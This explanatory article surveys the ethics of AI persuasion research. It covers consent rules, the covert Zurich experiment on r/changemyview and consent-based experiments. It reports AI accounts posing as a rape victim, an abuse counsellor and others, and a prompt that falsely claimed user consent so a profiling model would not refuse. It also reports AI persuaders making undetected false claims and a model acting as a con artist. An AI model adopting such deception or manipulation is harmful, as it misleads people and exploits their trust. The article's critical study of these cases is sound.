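# Simulated social networks as an alternative to covert manipulation experiments on real platforms

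## Why manipulation is hard to study ethically

Researchers who study online manipulation examine whether social media accounts can covertly change what people believe or do, and how to stop them. Much of this work now concerns accounts run by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write posts and replies in almost any voice for very little money. Evidence of how such accounts affect real people is hard to get. In 2025, researchers drew widespread condemnation for putting AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users. Some researchers now propose running such tests on a software copy of a social network, in which language models also play the users.

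Manipulation is hard to study ethically because a study should observe people behaving as they ordinarily do, but it should also have their agreement. Observing ordinary behavior matters for *ecological validity*, which is how far a finding made in a study setting holds in ordinary life. People who know that a thread contains AI accounts trying to change their minds will probably read the replies more warily, argue back, or guess at the answer the researchers hope for. But if they aren't told about the accounts, they haven't agreed to take part in the study.

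Most research on people faces some version of this problem. Researchers running a drug trial can tell patients that half of them will get a placebo, and the drug will still act on the body. Manipulation is harder to study because concealment is often part of what researchers want to test, and telling participants about the manipulation removes it.

### Terms

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The distinction is less clear when a message does both. Suppose an AI account posts a sound argument about rent control, with accurate figures, and introduces itself as a nurse who rents. Readers can check the figures but not the claim about who is speaking. If they give the argument more weight because they think it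 comes from a nurse, part of its effect comes from deceit. Here, deceit about who is speaking counts as manipulation, even when the argument is good.

An *influence operation* is an organised campaign that uses coordinated accounts to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Two hundred accounts that secretly answer to one operator and agree with each other in public qualify even if every post is true, whereas one person lying about their job does not.

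The other terms concern the conduct of researchers. *Informed consent* is a person's agreement to take part after researchers have explained what the study involves. *Deception* means misleading participants about the study or leaving them unaware of what it is about. *Debriefing* means telling participants afterwards what the researchers concealed and why. A Dutch trial, *Effect of Source Type and Protective Message on the Critical Evaluation of News Messages on Facebook*, followed the usual order. Participants gave consent, judged three messages, answered questions about whether they had noticed a warning or a news source, and then read an explanation of what the research was for. Debriefing can correct a false belief but does not make up for a lack of consent at the start.

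### When a review board may waive consent

In the United States, for example, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support, and it specifies when researchers may skip consent. The government first published the rule in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017. The revised version was still current in April 2026, according to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under the rule, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve a study before it starts. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution.

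Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a person becomes a human subject when researchers obtain and use information about them through intervention or interaction. Intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings for research purposes, and interaction includes communicating with them. Researchers do both when they have an AI account reply to a stranger to see whether the stranger's opinion changes. Research that only observes public behaviour can qualify for an exemption.

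Consent in this text is quite demanding. The researcher must tell each person that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what will happen and what risks are foreseeable. People must also learn that they may refuse, or leave at any time, without penalty. A board may waive consent, or approve a version with some of these elements missing, only if it finds and documents all of the following:

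- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
- If the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably do it with the identifying details removed.
- The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information after taking part.

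Researchers have a good case that getting consent for a covert manipulation study is impracticable, since asking would spoil the test. It is harder to show that the study poses minimal risk, which means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Researchers can argue that social media users run into bots and liars every day, so one more adds nothing unusual, but they usually want to do the study because they suspect that AI accounts are more effective than what people already face. If the treatment is dangerous enough to need studying, it is hard to argue that it is too mild to need consent. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a trivial topic or a weak treatment, but the result would then be less relevant to the cases that worry people.

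People disagree about what the condition on rights and welfare requires, and measurement can't settle the disagreement. One view is that deceiving someone for research wrongs them only if it harms them, so a harmless deception meets the condition. Another is that people have a right to decide whether to be research subjects, which every waiver of consent overrides. The drafters allowed waivers, so they cannot have held the second view in its strictest form, but they left review boards to decide how much weight to give it.

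Debriefing after a covert study is also difficult on an open forum. Researchers can message the people who replied to their accounts, but they have no way of finding everyone who read the exchange without replying.

One compromise is to ask people to consent to deception in advance. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies on adults from its ordinary requirements. If such a study deceives participants about its nature or purposes, HHS allows the exemption only if they agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. This works for a laboratory or a paid online panel, but not for a *covert field experiment*, which studies people in their ordinary setting without their knowledge.

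Boards should also leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces when they weigh its risks. This matters particularly for research on manipulation tactics, because the rule has boards consider whether a study could hurt the people in it but not whether somebody could later misuse the results.

Institutions may also choose not to apply the rule to research without federal money, according to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם*, reported in October that HHS plans to widen the exemptions for certain low-risk studies and clarify what counts as undue influence on participants. HHS has not yet published the wording of the new exemptions, so the conditions above still stand.

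An ethics board can approve a study that the platform forbids, because the board has no power to waive a company's terms of use. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* describes a study of how information spreads, in which the researchers built bots that imitated human behaviour and avoided Twitter's automated detection. A study can also comply with the platform's own policy and still lack meaningful consent, as in Facebook's best-known experiment.

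### The Facebook emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the site's stream of friends' posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether emotions pass between people who are not in the same room. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock worked at Cornell University.

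Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The omitted posts stayed visible on friends' own pages, and direct messages went through as usual.

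When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. A simple two-group comparison needs roughly 39,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, which partly explains why researchers want access to live platforms. However, the study measured words, and people can write slightly less cheerfully without feeling worse.

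The 2014 publication of Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's Facebook experiment caused a public outcry, mostly about consent. They had written that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, and that this acceptance was informed consent. That claim is hard to defend under the Common Rule, because accepting a general policy at sign-up does not tell users the purpose, length or procedures of a particular experiment, or let them leave it while keeping their account.

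No one had to apply that standard, though. Cornell's review board decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Verma stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

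Scholars disagreed about the case. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer, who thought the experiment morally acceptable and urged scientists to run more like it, and Recuber, who opposed it. The article itself holds that the experiment manipulated and harmed its participants. The claim of harm is hard to reconcile with an average effect of one word in a thousand, although a few vulnerable people could have been affected more. The objection about consent does not depend on whether anyone was harmed.

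Facebook's experiment was, if anything, milder than a covert test of AI accounts. Facebook hid real posts by users' friends, while a test of AI accounts invents the speakers and has them address people directly. Outside researchers also do not own the platform, so they must consider the company's rules as well as users' consent.

### Three questions and three kinds of study

The evidence on AI manipulation bears on at least three questions, though people often discuss it as if there were only one. Some of these questions are much easier to study than others.

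One question is whether a single text or conversation changes a reader's mind. A simple way to test this is to show people the message and compare their attitudes with those of a group that did not see it. Simon writes that the best evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Simon also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are in the conversation.

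Researchers also want to know how coordinated AI accounts behave, including whether they divide up the work, repeat each other's claims or switch tactics when one fails, and what traces they leave for a platform to detect. Studying this requires many accounts interacting over some time, but it does not necessarily require a real person to receive their messages.

The third question is which defences work. A platform might remove suspicious accounts, limit how far their posts travel, or teach users to recognise common tricks. Testing a defence means running a similar campaign with and without it. The result depends on how the attackers adapt and how people respond, so this question has the difficulties of the other two. Studying attackers or audiences alone may not be enough, because a message that persuades in a chat window may go unread on a crowded platform, and a well-coordinated campaign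 may convince nobody.

Researchers have three main ways to study manipulation. In covert field experiments, they observe real people in their ordinary surroundings without their consent. In experiments with consent, volunteers use a chatbot, answer a survey or browse an imitation of a platform. For example, *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports five studies on Yourfeed, a mock social media site. All participants gave informed consent, then scrolled through a feed of between 54 and 120 posts and marked the ones they would share or like. The researchers told them to browse as they usually would, which people on a real platform do without instruction.

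The remaining option is a *simulated network*, a software copy of a social platform whose users are language-model agents, so no real person is exposed to manipulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect of its actions and adapts. It describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that assembles the model's instructions, keeps track of what has happened and calls the model again. Most agents in such a network are *simulated users*. Each has a persona, perhaps a 52-year-old electrician who distrusts newspapers, and reads, posts and reacts as that person might. Other agents, the *operator agents*, carry out the influence campaign. Researchers can stop the run, change one thing and start again, which they cannot do with a real public. What they can learn about people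 depends on *fidelity*, meaning how closely simulated users' responses match those of real users. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), a review of language models in social research, reports that simulated survey respondents tend to answer more alike than real members of the same group do. A simulated public with too little disagreement could make a campaign look stronger or weaker than it would be among real people.

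## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known covert field experiment on AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion they hold and ask others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply leads the original poster to reconsider, the poster awards its author a *delta* (∆), the mathematical symbol for change. Deltas are public and the forum counts them, so researchers can see which arguments worked without running a survey.

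Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post arguments on r/changemyview without telling the forum's members, its moderators or Reddit. The researchers have stayed anonymous. They described the study in an unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote before the experiment had finished.

### How the study worked

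Software first screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because at least one model's training data ended that year. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them. In the *generic* condition, a language model received only the post's title and text. In the *personalised* condition, it also received estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the *community-aligned* condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas before the study.

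For each post, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies. Another model picked a winner by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The researchers say a team member reviewed every comment for harmful content. A semi-automated account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. These steps are simple enough for others to reuse. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

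The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded the posts that later disappeared from the forum and counted how many of the AI comments on the remaining 478 had earned a delta.

| Condition | Share of comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th percentile |
| Personalised | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th percentile |
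| Community-aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th percentile |
| Human comments | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | – |

The last column compares each condition with people who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the study. The researchers also ranked the AI comments against "experts", regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The personalised and generic comments ranked above 96 percent of these experts. The researchers concluded that language models surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

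### How far to trust the numbers

Only the three AI treatments were randomly assigned to posts, which makes differences between them fairly easy to interpret. Personalised comments earned deltas 18.0 percent of the time and generic ones 16.8 percent, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Profiling the posters, the study's most intrusive step, therefore produced no detectable gain, although The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* credits personalised AI with the most persuasive power. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from profiling.

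The community-aligned model did worse than both, by 8 or 9 percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, each gap is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

The comparison with people is much weaker, because human commenters chose which posts to answer rather than being assigned them at random. Some wrote only a line or two, while each AI comment was the best of sixteen drafts and typically ran to more than 200 words. The researchers checked whether the AI accounts did better because they replied faster, and found that they did not. They also favored the human commenters in the count by crediting a direct reply with any delta awarded later in the conversation beneath it. But they had no way to adjust for effort. A fairer test would have paid skilled writers to answer randomly chosen posts with the same care. The Atlantic's *'The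 Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out that the comparison also assumes none of the human commenters were using AI.

Another problem is that the researchers discarded 55 percent of the posts they had commented on because the posts were later deleted. The AI accounts' replies may have affected which posts survived. For example, if posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would be easier to persuade than average.

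The three rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving posts. In a rough worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the overall rate falls from about 15 percent to just under 7 percent. The Decoder gives later totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or just under 8 percent. Both figures are more than twice the human rate, which might also fall if it included deleted posts. So the deletions may have inflated the result, but they probably don't explain all of it.

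It is also unclear how well a delta measures a change in belief. The abstract reproduces a discussion in which a poster proposes higher pay for teachers whose subjects are hard to staff. The poster gives one delta to a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored, and another to someone who argues for paying all teachers more. The poster doesn't clearly give up the original view in either case. Deltas are also public, so people may award them partly to be gracious or to show that they are open-minded. A delta records only that a reply made an impression at the time, not whether the poster still thought differently a month later.

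The researchers also reported that the forum's members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and suggested that networks of AI accounts could blend seamlessly into online communities. Reddit's systems did better than its users, hiding the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers tried to launch within two weeks, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A Reddit spokesperson said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit hasn't explained how it identified them, and it may have relied on the accounts' behaviour rather than their text. The other 13 accounts lasted long enough to run the experiment.

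### Consent, false identities and broken rules

Neither the posters nor the people who read the exchanges had agreed to take part in a study. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. Members found out on 26 April from the moderators' post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). In the United States, the study would have had trouble meeting the minimal-risk condition for waiving consent.

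In their instructions to the model that profiled posters, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media published the text in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers presumably wanted to stop the model from refusing.

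The accounts also claimed false identities. The moderators listed comments in which accounts posed as a victim of rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen how a "men vs women" narrative hurt vulnerable people. One account claimed to have been a surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy.

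These claims were common. Jaidka and Ahmed studied 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission, and found that 42.9 percent claimed a social, professional or personal identity and 67.2 percent either claimed one or referred to someone else's. The second category is broad, because their coding treats a mention of "teenagers" as a reference to identity. Compared with human arguments on the forum, the AI comments appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources and less on experience.

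The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. None of the three conditions varied whether the accounts could lie about themselves, so the delta rates mix the effect of good arguments with the effect of deceit about who was making them. The released comments can't be used to separate the two effects, because they aren't labeled by condition or model.

Profiling the posters raised a separate privacy problem. Their old comments were public, but someone who mentions their age in one thread and their city in another has not agreed to let strangers compile a profile that also guesses their ethnicity and politics. The researchers replied that they had used only broad characteristics and a two-step process to protect privacy. The Decoder found that this did not fully match their preregistered plan, which included instructions for the model to use personal information to make its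 arguments more persuasive.

Finally, the study broke the forum's rules, which ban bots and require people to disclose AI-generated text. Reddit's site-wide rules also forbid misleading impersonation, and a moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that it would be a stretch to say the accounts had not done this. The forum's own rules apply even if the site-wide rule is meant only to stop people from posing as somebody who exists. The researchers admitted breaking the rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but said the topic was important enough to justify it.

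### The case for testing on people who don't know

The researchers' main defence was ecological validity. Earlier experiments had often relied on paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, whereas the targets of a real influence operation suspect nothing. The researchers concluded that "an unaware setting was necessary".

Some evidence now suggests that the setting matters a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation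 moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla's result supports the researchers' premise that a persuasion experiment can give a misleading picture of ordinary life. But it doesn't isolate the effect of awareness, because the stealth chatbot argued only when the topic arose, and so probably argued much less. Kalla also concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger.

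Behaviour on the forum is also unusual. Its members ask strangers to argue with them, read the replies, and have a formal way to concede a point. This makes them more like the people in Kalla's open conversation than like someone scrolling past a political post. The experiment was realistic in one important way, since the posters did not suspect AI, but we can learn little from it about platforms where people have not asked anyone to change their minds.

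Even if the users had to be unaware of the experiment, the researchers could have told the moderators about it privately without affecting how anyone responded to the comments. The moderators say they would have refused, which is presumably part of why the researchers did not ask. If so, keeping the plan from the moderators served to avoid a refusal and had little to do with ecological validity.

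The argument from realism is also weaker for the invented identities. Real manipulators lie about who they are, so a study of manipulation might have reason to test such lies. But a study designed to test them would have given some accounts a false identity and others none, and compared the two groups.

### Risk, benefit and ethics approval

The researchers called the study low-risk. They said they had checked every comment and that none advocated harmful positions. The 13 remaining accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that receives around 7,000. In its reply to the moderators' complaint, the university agreed that the risks were minimal.

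The Decoder's examples make the checking look lax. One account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities and supported the death penalty for drunk drivers who cause fatal accidents. The researchers might defend such comments by saying that members of a debating forum expect to read extreme views, but that doesn't justify having an invented survivor sympathize with, or contradict, someone who writes about sexual violence.

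Critics were at least as worried about the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The moderators similarly said that people come to the forum to talk to other people, and that an experiment of this kind affects the whole community. Gilbert did not report a measured fall in participation. But the researchers' review of individual comments could not have caught the risk to trust, since even a harmless comment from a fake person gives readers a reason to distrust the next one.

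The researchers defended the experiment as a public benefit, arguing that anyone can already use language models to sway elections or incite hatred, and that evidence from a controlled study could help platforms prepare. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes them as saying that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The moderators replied that the study showed nothing new, and noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without exposing anyone there to AI comments.

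The moderators overstated this a little, since a test on downloaded posts can't show how an unsuspecting poster responds. But other methods did produce the broad finding. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that it was consistent with earlier laboratory experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that AI beat even world championship debaters in experiments with recruited participants.

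The last part of the defence was ethics approval. In April 2024 the researchers asked a faculty ethics committee to review a project of four studies on using AI to reduce polarisation. The committee called one of them, which would put chatbots in online forums, "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. They did not comply with the rules, and it is hard to see how they informed participants as much as possible. The university says the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force, so approval meant much less than it would from a US review board.

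The moderators also say in their post that the researchers changed the study after the review, moving from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling.

### Withdrawal and aftermath

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to advise against publication. They argued that publishing would encourage other researchers to do the same thing. The university initially disagreed, telling them that the committee had no legal power to stop publication, that the project yielded important insights, and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. But it gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

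The university's position changed after the moderators' post on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. By the end of the month, the university had announced an investigation and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

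Many scholars were just as critical. The verdict in The Atlantic's headline came from Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at Georgia Tech. Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, thought the experiment was much worse than Facebook's emotional contagion study. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology, called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) and warned that companies use such scandals as a reason to restrict legitimate research. One of the researchers behind the experiment wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

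By the end of April, the researchers had given up their plan to publish. In early May they apologised in full and promised not to run such an experiment again, according to Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025). They said they had permanently stopped using the data. No journal had published the paper, so there was nothing to retract. The researchers closed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy.

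As a result, the headline figures are still circulating without the data needed to check them. The moderators had a reasonable case for withholding the paper, because researchers who expect to publish their results have more reason to ignore a community's rules. But the preliminary results had already reached the press, so withdrawing the paper did more to prevent scrutiny of the claims than to stop them from spreading.

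Reddit said it had improved its tools for detecting similar accounts. It also said it would do more to verify that its users are human, as Marketplace reported in *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). By late 2026, neither Reddit nor the university appeared to have said publicly what became of the legal demands or the investigation.

Field experiments on Reddit continued, however. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) collected the data for *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* between April 2025, the month the Zurich study became public, and January 2026. They had ethics approval from the London School of Economics. They used two accounts, one that looked like an ordinary user and one that was openly identified as a bot. The accounts gave out symbolic awards, worth about a dollar each, with a short message that praised the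 recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or said the post had won a lottery. The researchers avoided politics, mental health and other sensitive subjects.

The procedure they describe has no step for asking recipients to take part before sending them the award. It was also somewhat deceptive, because the researchers assigned the compliments at random. But a stranger's compliment on your reasoning is much milder than being drawn into a debate about abuse with someone who has invented a history of it.

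Across 2,442 posts and comments, the awards did not make people more active. Recipients of a lottery award from the bot wrote somewhat less afterwards than people who got nothing. That finding is tentative, because the researchers made many comparisons and did not apply the statistical correction they had planned. Users seem fairly resistant to this kind of nudge, but Oda and colleagues caution that they may not be as resistant to more sophisticated schemes that simulate human conversation, as the Zurich accounts did.

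## Experiments on people who agreed to take part

The Zurich researchers kept their experiment secret to see how AI persuasion works on people who don't expect it. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from studies that concealed much less. In these studies, researchers asked people to rate AI arguments that nobody ever posted, paid volunteers to talk to chatbots, hid persuasion inside a chatbot that participants used for weeks, and built an imitation social network for people to browse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google, presents a framework for testing manipulation based on similar studies, in which people interact with AI in specific contexts.

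These designs impose much less on participants than a covert field experiment does, but none has yet exposed a whole community to a coordinated campaign.

### Rating replies to old posts

OpenAI uses old posts from r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models are, without posting anything to the forum. OpenAI (2025) described the test in the system card, or safety report, for its o3-mini model. The company collected posts and persuasive replies people had written to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters then read a post with either a human or an AI reply, and scored the reply from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness.

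From 3,000 of these ratings, OpenAI estimated the chance that a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one. If the AI replies were about as good as the human ones, that chance would be roughly 50 percent. It was between 80 and 90 percent for o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI said clearly superhuman performance would be well above 95 percent.

These results don't contradict the higher rankings in the Zurich study. The Zurich researchers compared the overall success rate of their AI comments with that of regular users, while OpenAI compared individual replies and picked human replies that were already persuasive.

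The main weakness of OpenAI's test is that the raters aren't defending opinions of their own. In one example post, the writer argues that guests should take their shoes off by default. A rater who has never thought about shoes can give a clever reply 5 out of 5 without changing their mind about anything, while the writer might admire the reply and still keep the rule. The raters also judge only a single reply, so the test doesn't measure the effect of any argument that follows. OpenAI warned that talking to a model repeatedly over weeks or months could have effects that its tests don't capture.

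The ethical problems are minor. The procedure OpenAI describes does not include asking permission from the people who wrote the old posts and replies, but no AI account contacted them or tried to change their minds. The raters knew that they were judging arguments. For a company that only wants to know whether its new model argues better than its last one, this procedure is probably good enough.

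OpenAI has also run tests without people. In one, a model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the target, who has $100 and is told to be rational about it. A version of o3-mini without its final safety training got some money in 79 percent of conversations, but only 9 percent of the total available. The model's apparent skill as a con artist therefore depends heavily on which measure is used. GPT-4o also may not guard its money as a person would.

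### Paying people to talk to a persuader

A more direct approach is to measure people's opinions before and after trying to change them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, and they rated the position again after a text conversation that typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. To help the humans compete, the researchers offered the most skilled persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare.

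The AI systems still beat every group. The figures below are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

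The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more.

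This matters for social media, where posts are often short. A single AI account that writes a few sentences at a time may have no advantage over a skilled human. But an operator with hundreds of accounts could divide the 37 claims among them, and readers might find the claims more convincing because they seem to come from many people. The experiments can't show whether this would work, because each conversation had only one persuader.

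The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they think. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After talking to an AI or one of these canvassers, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. But the sums were small, and it is probably easier to give away part of an unexpected bonus than money you already had.

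These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers offered participants a new bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

All participants gave informed consent, and review bodies at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The Zurich researchers withheld the same information from Reddit users, so at least that part of their concealment was possible in a study with consent. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study and could end the conversation after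 the second exchange.

Although participants had consented, some probably left with false beliefs about British policy. Some of the AI models made far more inaccurate claims than the human persuaders did, and participants were largely unable to tell. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A debriefing would not correct these false beliefs unless it told each person which claims were wrong.

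The participants had also volunteered, and the researchers paid them for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that AI has not repeated its success in the real world, because we should be able to see the effects by now. This seems too confident, since a covert campaign that worked would be hard to notice. But the studies can't show whether AI persuades people in the real world, because they guarantee the persuader an attentive reader.

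### Does it matter that participants know?

Knowing that they are in a study could make people more suspicious than usual, or more trusting. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* notes that telling people they would talk to an AI as part of a scientific study may have made the AI seem more neutral.

An AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to one. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments whose participants knew in advance that they would be speaking with an AI. The chatbots still moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

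A better test is to warn some participants and not others. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Among participants told that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. This was an estimated 1.8 points less than without the warning, with a 95 percent interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. The warning probably made little difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial one.

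A warning might matter more on a forum, where users who suspect that an account is fake can ignore it. The people in these experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation, so they heard the AI's arguments whether or not they trusted it.

### Hiding the persuasion but not the study

Researchers can also hide the persuasion from people who know they are in a study. Kalla's eight-week experiment appears to have done this. The participants must have known they were in some kind of study, because Kalla had to measure their views and give them a chatbot. But the people in the stealth group can't have known that their chatbot would argue against their opinion on an economic policy, or the persuasion would not have been stealthy.

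How meaningful the participants' consent was depends on what Kalla told them before and after the study, which the paper's abstract does not specify. Researchers can generally get meaningful consent without revealing a study's exact purpose. They could truthfully tell people that the study is about how they use chatbots, that the chatbot may behave in ways the researchers will explain only at the end, and that they can leave at any time. People can then decide whether they trust the researchers enough to accept those terms.

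This consent is weaker than ordinary consent, since someone who would happily try out a chatbot might object to it lobbying them about taxes. It is still much better than no consent, because participants know who is studying them and can leave, and the researchers can contact all of them afterwards to explain what happened. A false cover story would be worse, because people would be agreeing to a study that isn't taking place. In the United States, an eight-week study would probably be too long for the exemption for brief studies with agreed deception, so a review board would have to approve the altered consent under the ordinary rules.

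The Zurich researchers' claim that they needed an "unaware setting" therefore combines two kinds of secrecy. A realistic test of covert persuasion may require hiding from people which messages are meant to persuade them, but it doesn't require hiding that they are in a study. People who know they are in a study may behave somewhat differently, but after several weeks of ordinary use they have probably stopped thinking about it much.

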